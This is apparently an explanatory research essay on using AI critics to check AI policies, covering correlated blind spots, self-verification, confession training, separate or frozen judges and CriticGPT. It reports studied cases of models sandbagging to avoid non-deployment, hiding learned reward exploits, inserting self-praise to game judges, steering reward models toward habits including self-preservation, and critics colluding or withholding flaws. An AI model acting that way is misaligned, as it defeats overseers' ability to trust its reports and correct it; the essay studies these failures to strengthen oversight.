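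A similar overlap may partly explain why the policy trained by Dash and colleagues learned nothing measurable from a frozen copy of itself.

### Why checking can still be easier than producing

Solving a Sudoku requires searching for the right numbers, while checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. A model can therefore catch errors in work that it could not reliably have got right. The file-sharing bug is similar, because it's easy to work out what happens when one folder's name begins with another's once someone asks.

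Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much accuracy rises when only the answers a checker accepts are kept, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. If a model gets 60% of its answers right, and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic and mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

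Models gained least from checking their own answers. The strongest reasoning models in the study gained almost nothing, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 models' outputs. A second check can then catch only the errors that the same model missed the first time.

Models can still catch some of their own errors on hard problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to frontier mathematics problems. They judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. Calling every step correct would only have matched the share of correct steps, so the models must have flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

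Asking a narrower question can help too. Jin and colleagues had a model name one visual detail that would separate its answer from a rival answer, then look for that detail in the image without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong approvals and 12.1% of the right ones. The same model could therefore detect some of the errors, but most of the wrong approvals remained.

### What more critiques can fix

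Suppose a critic misses 20% of flaws, and a developer asks it for eight critiques of each answer. If every critique misses flaws at random, all eight miss a given flaw with probability

0.2⁸ ≈ 0.0000026

or about 3 in a million. Now suppose that 15% of flaws are invisible to the model, and that it misses each of the others at random with probability m. For a single critique to miss 20% overall, m must satisfy

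0.15 + 0.85m = 0.20

so m is about 0.059. Eight critiques then miss

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059⁸ ≈ 0.15

| Number of critiques | Flaws missed if all misses are random | Flaws missed if 15% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 15.0% |

Sampling more critiques helps catch flaws that a single critique missed by chance, but not flaws in a blind spot that the critic and the answer share. A developer who measures only how often one critique misses a flaw cannot tell which of these causes the misses.

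Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what this means for the answers that pass. Suppose a share p of answers is correct, a share s of the wrong ones is invisible to the critic, and the critic never rejects a correct answer. However many critiques an answer has to pass, the share of approved answers that are correct cannot exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)s)

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.15, the limit is 87%.

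Some flaws are hard for a checker to see but not invisible to it. In one of Han's calculations, half of the answers are correct, and a checker accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. It accepts some wrong answers much more readily than others, so two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Of the answers that pass ten checks, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times as many as if the checks were independent. The errors that survive the early checks are the ones the checker is least likely to catch, so each further check removes a smaller share of them.

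### The same error in someone else's text

Sometimes a model misses an error only because of where the error appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors either into a user's message or into the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The "self-correction blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

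If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time in the user condition and 28% of the time in the other condition, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two. The average blind spot for 14 models without long reasoning was 64.5%.

The model can correct the error when a user appears to have made it, so this is not a shared blind spot, despite the name. It is closer to withholding a correction without a motive. Tsui attributes it to fine-tuning data in which people and models almost never correct themselves. In five common datasets, the median example contained no correction word such as "wait" or "however", while in two collections of reasoning-model outputs the medians were 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, and reasoning models had little or none.

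The result is less encouraging for natural errors, the mistakes models make on their own. Presenting these mistakes as if a user had written them removes much of the self-attribution bias, but the models Tsui tested still caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or failed to use it.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

A critic with different weights helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Agreement was higher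 between models from the same developer, and also between accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that would tempt any reasoner. Errors in the answer key would also contribute, since every good model would give the same right answer on those questions and be marked wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adjust for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Their measure, CAPA, is

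CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of five-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on 1%, so chance agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.4. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice.

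Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model scored 41%. A judge can thus favour a model that shares its mistakes even if the judge doesn't prefer its own work.

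### What is agreement worth?

A critic's approval is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the critic approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers are right, and the critic approves 95% of those. If the critic also approves 20% of the wrong answers, an approved answer has a 0.76/(0.76 + 0.04) = 95% chance of being right. If the critic shares most of the policy's mistakes and approves 70% of the wrong answers, that chance is 0.76/(0.76 + 0.14) = 84%, only slightly higher than the 80% before review.

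Adding critics helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, statisticians estimate that the panel carries as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that checked labels for online shopping, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested panels that chose the better of two answers.

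| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three models in the last row were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With so few errors, a handful of wrong reference labels could raise that figure a lot. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation for the ten small judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so this is weak evidence that the same holds for the strongest models.

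### Are models from different developers becoming more alike?

Among the strongest models, sharing a developer seems to have little effect on how similar their errors are. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Goel, Strüber and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and also found that better models made more similar mistakes. *SynthAVE* did find a benefit from mixing families, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

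The cause of shared blind spots is uncertain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests overlapping web data, similar training on human feedback and similar network designs. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three developers' models. These probably overstate the overlap in blind spots, since two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads have identical errors without sharing any blind spot. Hossain and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes judges more alike and found that it slightly lowered the correlation in three small models.

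These results mostly compare strong models with weak ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. The differences between models changed significantly on 21 text measures and grew on 14 of them, although the overall meaning of the models' answers became more similar. The study covered open-ended writing and did not measure errors, which models can share even when their wording differs. For example, two reviews of the file-sharing function could differ in every sentence and both overlook anna.

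### How training enlarges a blind spot

A shared blind spot becomes more harmful when the critic's verdict is the reward. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right, 25% contain errors the critic can detect, and 15% contain errors it can't. If training eliminates the answers the critic rejects and makes the rest proportionally more likely, 80% of answers will be right and 20% will contain errors the critic can't detect. The policy's error rate has halved, but the critic, which used to catch 25 of every 40 wrong answers, now catches none, and the errors it can't detect have risen from 15% to 20% of answers.

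If the critic also rejects some right answers, selection can favour the errors it cannot see. Suppose it passes every invisible error but only 90% of right answers. Each round of selection multiplies the ratio of right answers to invisible errors by 0.9. If that ratio starts at 4 to 1, the errors outnumber the right answers after 14 rounds.

Zhou's self-judging experiment on school mathematics showed this drift towards mistakes the judge misses. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a milder method, which trains a model on a stronger model's corrections of answers that a checker rejected. Errors the checker accepts never enter the training data. In theory, the error rate should therefore level off near the initial error rate times the share of errors that the checker accepts.

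They could not confirm this limit because the training made their models worse. The checker's estimates did not show the damage. In one run, its estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

Blind spots can also grow because better models make subtler mistakes. Rajput and colleagues held the checker fixed and found that it accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion weights and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency across 15 models in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. When a model critiques itself, the critic improves along with the policy, but it may not improve enough to catch the subtler mistakes. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, models that solved more problems also accepted a larger share of their own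 wrong answers.

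## Which separations of roles help, and what does each leave open?

A developer can separate the critic from the policy to varying degrees. The critic can read the answer in a new conversation, have its own reward or weights, or come from another company. A person or program can also give the verdict instead of the critic. Stricter separations usually cost more, and no single one removes all three problems of withholding, collusion and shared blind spots.

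### A fresh context

The change that needs the least extra compute is to paste the answer into a new conversation before asking for a critique, which requires reading the answer a second time. This removes the extra leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured when an answer appeared in the model's own turn. But it doesn't remove any incentive the critic has to approve the answer, and the critic still knows no more about the task than the writer did.

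Having the critic solve the problem before it gives a verdict can also help. When Zhou asked a small Qwen model to verify wrong answers to mathematics problems, it accepted 71.9% of them. When the prompt required the model to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the wrong answer. Zhou then trained a policy on a similar reward, with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

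The judge's own answer was right 97% of the time in the prompting test, so it had the knowledge to reject wrong answers. But on a problem the model can't solve, its second attempt may repeat the first mistake. The method also needs an answer that can be compared with another, which security reviews and essays don't have.

### A reward for honesty alone

OpenAI's confessions are reports that a model writes on its own answers. They are rewarded separately from the answers, so the critic's share w in the payoff model is zero. Besides going through the instructions, each report has to name any doubts and judgement calls, and a separate reward model checks that it does. The main drawback is that the reports need a judge.

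The reward model assessed the evidence in the report, so OpenAI did not need labels showing whether the model had broken an instruction. Barak and colleagues therefore hope to add confessions to every training task, not just to special honesty tests, so that honesty training grows with capability training.

Their follow-up compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. A judge model sorted the confessions by whether they tied the bad behaviour to a failed objective, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed doubt about it, left it out, or denied it. When the model had misbehaved, training made full admissions more common, mostly in place of expressions of doubt. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because it already reported this correctly most of the time before training.

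In a test of sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, full admissions instead became rarer after training. The model learns that its developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer wrongly. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. This fits the theory behind confessions, since a judge can confirm that an answer is wrong much more easily than it can confirm why the model gave it.

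Confessions can miss problems that the report's questions don't cover, as well as lapses the model was unaware of. Barak and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning may reveal problems the questions don't cover. In many of their tests, a monitor detected less from confessions than from the written reasoning, although some of those tests measured the influence of a hint rather than wrongdoing.

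A model could also admit small faults and leave out a serious one. Suppose the judge notices when a model omits subtle tampering in 1 of 200 cases, but misunderstands a truthful account of it and marks it as wrong in 1 of 20. The model then earns more on average by leaving the tampering out. A large bonus for the most serious confirmed admission would reverse this, but only if the judge understands such admissions often enough.

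Some evidence suggests that training a model to report certain faults honestly also makes it more honest about others. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned models to make factual errors and then confess them. The models became more likely to admit hidden objectives when questioned, even when they were pressured in the prompt to conceal them.

### A separately trained copy

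A developer can give the critic its own weights without building a second full model. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) did this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The model answers with the adapter off and critiques the answer with it on, so training the critic cannot change the answers. But if the developer keeps training the main weights, the critic changes too, because it consists mostly of those weights.

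Dietz and colleagues tested a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had learned to exploit a rater's invented preferences, such as a liking for country populations in brackets. The model had also learned to deny doing this, and it never admitted it when asked to review its own answers. With an adapter switched on, it flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a preference and wrongly flagged 4.7% of clean ones. An ordinary Llama model flagged 46.1% and 1.7%, respectively.

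The adapter's training examples contained none of the invented preferences. One version also left out every topic related to gaming rewards and still caught 96.3%. A separately trained copy can therefore report what the original has learned to withhold. However, Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results for the best of two to four prompts. Their reviewer also had no reward tied to the policy's. If it did, separate weights would not stop the two from learning to approve each other's work. The adapter also adds no new knowledge, so it may not help a model that fails to detect that ann can open anna's files.

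### A frozen earlier version

Freezing the judge stops it from becoming more lenient, but the policy can still learn which errors the judge accepts. The developer also has to run a second model.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a policy trained against a frozen critic that gave scores rather than written critiques. Between updates 250 and 1,500, the critic's score on the training problems rose from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Better frozen critics also failed within a few hundred updates. Only regularly retraining the critic on the policy's own outputs prevented this. The method passes gradients through the critic, so the policy receives exact directions for raising the critic's score. Ordinary reinforcement learning supplies only the score, which should make exploitation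 slower.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found a frozen critic more durable. In the runs that trained normally, its ability to rank correct attempts above wrong ones did not decline significantly over 310 steps. When the critic's continuous score was used directly as the reward, the policy at first scored 29.2% on a mathematics competition, compared with 25.0% for a policy trained with true answers. Its performance then declined as it exploited the score's remaining bias toward certain answer lengths. A frozen critic's ranking of answers may therefore remain useful after its exact scores are no longer safe to use as a reward.

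In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge gave each answer a probability of being right. The researchers adjusted these probabilities to match the accuracy of answers from four other models, then froze the judge. Across 25,600 answers from the policy in training, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The policy gained less than this might suggest, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, and even a perfect judge of correctness could not rank the answers in such a group.

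A frozen judge also keeps its old habits and gaps in knowledge, so it may teach the policy little, as Dash and colleagues found.

### A critic from another developer

An outside critic shares no weights with the policy, and the policy's reward doesn't update the critic. It is also unlikely to recognise an answer as its own writing and favour it for that reason. But the developer has to pay for access, may have to show unreleased work to a competitor, and is subject to terms of use that can restrict training on the critic's outputs.

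A critic that is a different model from the one it judges is less likely to withhold criticism, though it may still have learned elsewhere to avoid harsh verdicts. Collusion is harder when the two models aren't identical copies, but it remains possible if training rewards both when the critic approves. Whether the critic catches the other model's blind spots depends on which models the developer combines, since leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

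### A weaker critic

A weaker critic takes less compute to run and is probably less capable of elaborate deception, but it also understands less of the answer it reviews. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether such a critic is useful, but it had a different job in each.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a small model criticise a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. On IFEval, the share of correct answers rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On 60 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, although the critic could solve only 40.0% of them. Even when the critic didn't find the exact error, a hint to check a boundary case could be enough if the larger model could use it.

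Part of the improvement may come from having a second try. Jin and colleagues didn't report how well the larger model did when it revised without a critique, but they did test critiques chosen because they had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even with these, the larger model got at least one of 16 revised answers right on 88.0% of the IFEval prompts, compared with 77.8% for 16 unrevised answers. The critiques' content mattered more on a set of difficult science questions, where this figure was 83.3% with the worst critiques, 83.8% without any, and 90.4% with ordinary ones.

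They also used the critiques for training, keeping each one only if the revised answer was correct and a second check found the critique relevant. They then trained the larger model to answer as it would have if it had seen the critique. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. The weak model never had to decide which answers were right, because the correctness check determined this.

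In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) had a generator write reasoning to accompany a finished answer and used a critic to distinguish this text from real reasoning by Qwen-family models. Wang first used a critic smaller than the generator, assuming that a smaller model could judge a larger one, but the critic learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It still scored well on held-out pairs, but it gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator. Wang describes this in a single paragraph without figures, so it is an observation rather than a measured result.

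Wang's critic judged whether text was authentic, not whether it was correct. Superficial features can be enough to tell real text from generated text, and a generator that learned to remove those features would not necessarily reason better. In Jin and colleagues' work, the stronger model could ignore a bad hint, and the correctness check kept most harmful critiques out of training. A weak critic is therefore safer as a source of suggestions than as the source of the reward. Neither paper shows how to tell the critic's good suggestions from its bad ones when there is no correctness check.

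### A person or program gives the verdict

If a program judges the outputs instead of a model, models can no longer earn a reward just by approving each other's work. Once someone has written the program, running it takes little compute. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, warns that a policy can raise a judge's score by inserting praise for its own prediction. It bases part of the reward on a program that checks whether the predicted output is correct, so where only one output is correct, inserted praise earns nothing from that check.

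The program checks only what its developers thought to test. The function that exposes anna's tax return passes the usual tests, so a verdict based on them would reward it. People can consider more than a fixed test does, but they are slow and expensive, and RLHF can teach a policy to mislead them. If they rely on the critic to show them where to look, they may miss a flaw that it withholds. The critic also needs a reward for confirmed flaws, because an independent verdict on the answer doesn't by itself encourage a thorough critique.

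| Separation | Main cost | Withholding | Collusion | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | A second reading | Less leniency, same incentive | Remains possible | Shrinks only if the critic can solve the task afresh |
| Separate reward | A judge for critiques | Incentive gone where the judge can confirm flaws | Mutual approval no longer pays | Remains |
| Separately trained copy | Extra training and weights | Depends on the copy's reward | Depends on the copy's reward | Remains |
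| Frozen earlier version | A second model that falls behind | No new incentive, old habits remain | The judge can't adapt, but the policy can | Remains, and training can exploit it |
| Another developer's model | Fees, confidentiality, terms of use | Less likely | Less likely, but can still be learned | Shrinks, often only a little |
| Weaker critic | More missed flaws | Probably less deliberate | Probably less deliberate | Some errors differ, but subtle ones escape |
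| Human or program verdict | Labour, or tests that exist for few tasks | Gone only if confirmed flaws earn a reward | Approval alone no longer pays | Shrinks where people or tests know more |

### How a policy can shape a separate judge

Separate weights stop the policy's reward from changing the judge directly. But developers often train the judge on ratings of the policy's own answers, so the policy influences what the judge learns. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how a policy's habit can spread to the judge this way, even when the raters don't favour the habit.

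A policy might write well-explained code whenever it uses the flawed path check, and careless code whenever it uses a correct one. Raters who overlook the flaw choose the well-explained version, and their choice records which answer they preferred but not why. A reward model trained on many such choices can learn to reward the flawed check as well as the explanations. Training then makes the flawed check more common, even if the policy never planned this.

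Hahm and colleagues deliberately built such a policy from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the policy wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favor the word itself. When two answers differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", it ranked the answer without the word higher 79.4% of the time.

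The preference data nevertheless strongly favored answers that mentioned "AI". In 41.2% of pairs, the chosen answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse occurred in 0.12%. Human raters' choices were similarly skewed, at 36.1% and 1.3%. The resulting reward model preferred the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19.4% to almost 100% after training with this reward model.

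The effect depended on how the habit was related to answer quality. Choosing the best of 16 answers did not make the word "AI" more common when answers with and without it were about equally good, but it raised the share of answers containing it from 11.0% to 33.2% when those answers were only slightly better. Policies built in the same way amplified nine other habits, including promoting a brand, claiming that one gender is superior and seeking to preserve themselves.

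An independent judge did not prevent this. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models, and all four scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar. They still selected more answers with "AI" as the number of candidates grew, because those were the policy's better answers. Two ordinary models also mentioned "AI" more often after training on rewards learned from the skewed data, rising from 10.0% to 21.4% and from 11.0% to 15.0%. The habit can therefore spread through the judge to a policy in which it was never linked to quality.

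Known remedies that limited the habit of including "AI" in answers also limited improvement in answer quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the share of answers with "AI" to at most 59% and 67%, but the trained policies beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third design, the share reached 100% and the policy won more than 90% of comparisons. Retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers suppressed the habit by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly. A method for detecting the tampering had a false-positive rate of 56%.

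It is unknown whether such a link between a harmful habit and quality arises in normal training. A small share of skewed preference pairs may be enough to make the habit grow, since it also grew when only 5% of the pairs were skewed.

### When the judge keeps learning from the policy

Retraining the judge on new answers should correct its mistakes, but it also gives the policy continuing influence over it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop. Write θ for the policy's weights and φ*(θ) for the weights the judge reaches after training on that policy's answers. If J is the policy's average reward, less a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, then its true objective is

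F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

and the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The standard part, ∂J/∂θ, raises the probability of answers that the current judge scores highly. The steering part accounts for how current answers will change the judge's later scores. Ordinary training leaves out the steering part and treats the judge as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues show that this can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the judge's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors.

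It may seem odd that leaving out the steering part causes harm. When one set of weights writes and scores, the corresponding part of the gradient makes the judge more lenient. The difference is that Gauthier and colleagues assume the judge retrains on correct ratings. An overrated answer then leads to a correction that lowers its future score, so a policy that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. In a simplified form, the correction to an answer's reward is

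−(r − U) · s

where r is the judge's score, U is the answer's true value, and s measures how strongly retraining on the answer moves its score. Take s = 1. An answer worth 5 that the judge scores at 8 gets a correction of −3, and one worth 8 that the judge scores at 5 gets +3. Both end up with their true value.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds this correction to the reward. Since U is usually unknown, a practical version compares the judge's scores before and after its latest update. If an answer's score has fallen, the method treats the answer as overrated and lowers its reward further.

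Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a Llama model with one billion weights. A frozen Llama model supplied the "true" preferences, and another model compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard training in 63.2% of comparisons, while the practical version did so in only 54.6%. The theory also assumes the judge always has a single best set of weights, which large neural networks generally don't have.

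The remedy is unlikely to stop the kind of tampering that Hahm and colleagues studied. Their raters preferred the answers with the unwanted habit, so the judge was not overrating those answers by the raters' standard. If the raters also miss a flaw, a policy that accounts for its influence on the judge could even gain by steering the judge to favour answers with that flaw.

### The case for one model in both roles

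Using one model for both roles takes less compute than running two large models, and it avoids having a separate critic that falls behind as the policy improves. A developer at the frontier may also have no stronger model to use as a judge. In that case, it could use weaker models, which miss more of the policy's subtle errors, or a competitor's models, which may miss many of the same errors.

A critic that shares the writer's weights also has the writer's knowledge. This matters most when an answer looks harmless, as when a model mentions a country's population because it predicts that a rater will like the detail. Barak and colleagues argue that a confession written after the answer can also draw on the internal computations that produced the answer, including reasoning the model never wrote down. They haven't yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than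 about another model's.

In experiments by Dietz and colleagues, the best reviewer reread the answer with its adapter on, so its internal computations differed slightly from the original ones. Versions that kept the originals saved computation but were less accurate overall, at 85% to 87% compared with 96%. Much of the benefit of a shared model may therefore come from what its weights contain rather than from access to the exact computations behind an answer. If so, reviewing in a fresh context need not lose most of that benefit.

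For many developers, a sensible compromise is to use the same weights for the writer and the critic but reward them separately. The critic then has the writer's knowledge but no longer gains when the answer scores well. The money saved by sharing weights can pay for people, tests or unrelated models to check a sample of the answers for errors that neither role can detect.

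## Can a critic be trained to find the flaws a policy hides?

A critic with no stake in the answer still needs an incentive to search for flaws. Developers can reward it for reporting flaws that a checker confirms, and train it on answers whose flaws are hard to find. Both are difficult because a checker who doesn't know where the flaws are can't tell what a critique left out, and the flaws that matter most are often ones that nobody has noticed.

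### Bugs planted by people

OpenAI avoided this problem by paying people to insert the flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reads a question and an answer, quotes suspect passages and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT had written the same flawed path check as in the file-sharing function, and CriticGPT pointed out that users could bypass it by giving another folder a similar name.

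Training went as follows:

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, edited a subtle bug into it, and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor ran the current critic on the code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three tries. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The same contractor compared four critiques, three from models and one based on their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique included the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or raised petty or imaginary ones, and how good it was overall.
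4. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

OpenAI twice updated the critic used in the second step, so many of the later bugs had to go undetected by an early CriticGPT. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests.

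CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same checkpoint, but CriticGPT was not rewarded when ChatGPT's code scored well. It caught substantially more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Without critic training, ChatGPT also caught more planted bugs than the reviewers when asked for a critique, but a rough extrapolation suggests that matching CriticGPT through size alone would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute.

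### What planted bugs leave out

The 63% figure covers only errors that a human rater had already spotted when OpenAI collected them, so it is weak evidence about the errors people miss. Better evidence comes from ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had marked as flawless. When CriticGPT raised a problem with one of these answers, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered its rating. Second raters working without critiques lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but the critic did lead people to flaws that the first rater had missed.

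The planted bugs used to train CriticGPT differ from a model's own errors. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT learned to omit many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On ChatGPT's own errors, the trained critic could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, which they attribute partly to the critic being more cautious and partly to less training compute. Since ChatGPT could still point out more of these errors, the critic may have kept the ability to recognize them but stopped reporting them. If so, it withheld flaws because of a gap in the training data rather than a stake in the answer.

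CriticGPT also raised more imaginary and petty problems than human reviewers did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. OpenAI therefore added a search step that generates 28 candidate critiques and picks one by its reward-model score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it highlights. A larger bonus finds more bugs but raises more false alarms. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques removed some of the false claims, and the edited critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone.

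The critics failed on the hardest flaws in an experiment by McAleese and colleagues, who sampled ChatGPT many times on competition programming problems until they had one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed without running either program, and a critique of each didn't significantly help. The researchers suspect that one critique couldn't make up for the many attempts behind each program. Training creates a similar imbalance when a policy makes many attempts and the critic reads each one only once.

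They also never trained a policy on ratings made with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, but warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

### Rewarding a critic for better revisions

Human ratings are expensive, so *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for an automatic way to reward a critic. A policy answers a question, the critic comments on the answer, and the policy answers again. Both come from the same base model, but only the critic is trained. Rewarding the critic whenever the second answer was right, which seems the natural choice, failed to teach it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

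A critic can score fairly well without telling right answers from wrong ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70 of 100 first answers are right. A critic that approves everything leaves all 100 unchanged, while one that objects to everything leads the policy to fix 5 wrong answers and spoil 7 right ones. With one point for each right second answer, approving everything scores 70 and objecting to everything scores 68. Xi and colleagues also tried a reward that favours corrections, with 1 point for a wrong answer put right and 0.2 for a right answer that stays right. Under that reward, approving everything scores 70 × 0.2 = 14 and objecting to everything scores 5 + 63 × 0.2 = 17.6. A critic that could tell the answers apart would score 75 under the first reward and 19 under the second.

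In their training runs, the critic became too conservative under the plain reward and left many errors in place. Under the reward for corrections, it became too aggressive and turned more right answers into wrong ones. In both cases, it got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the second, its reward is

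(1 if the revised answer is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict on the original was correct)

with a penalty for moving too far from the critic that the first stage produced. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on MATH, a set of competition-style problems.

| Critic's training | Right answers after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, so no revision | 36.9% | – |
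| Imitating example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Reward for revisions only (the better of two methods) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Two stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Two stages, carried out twice | 51.0% | 86.5% |

The verdict reward seems to matter more than the order of the stages. A critic that skipped the first stage but received the verdict reward in the second gave correct verdicts 79.7% of the time. A critic trained in both stages, but without the verdict reward and the penalty in the second, did so 77.7% of the time. Wrong verdicts still lowered accuracy after revision, which rose from 48.6% to 53.3% when a program identified for the critic which answers needed revising.

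Both rewards depend on an answer key, so the method can't directly train a critic on questions whose answers nobody knows. A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the critic found a real flaw, since it may have rejected a wrong answer for a false reason.

### Checking the critique itself

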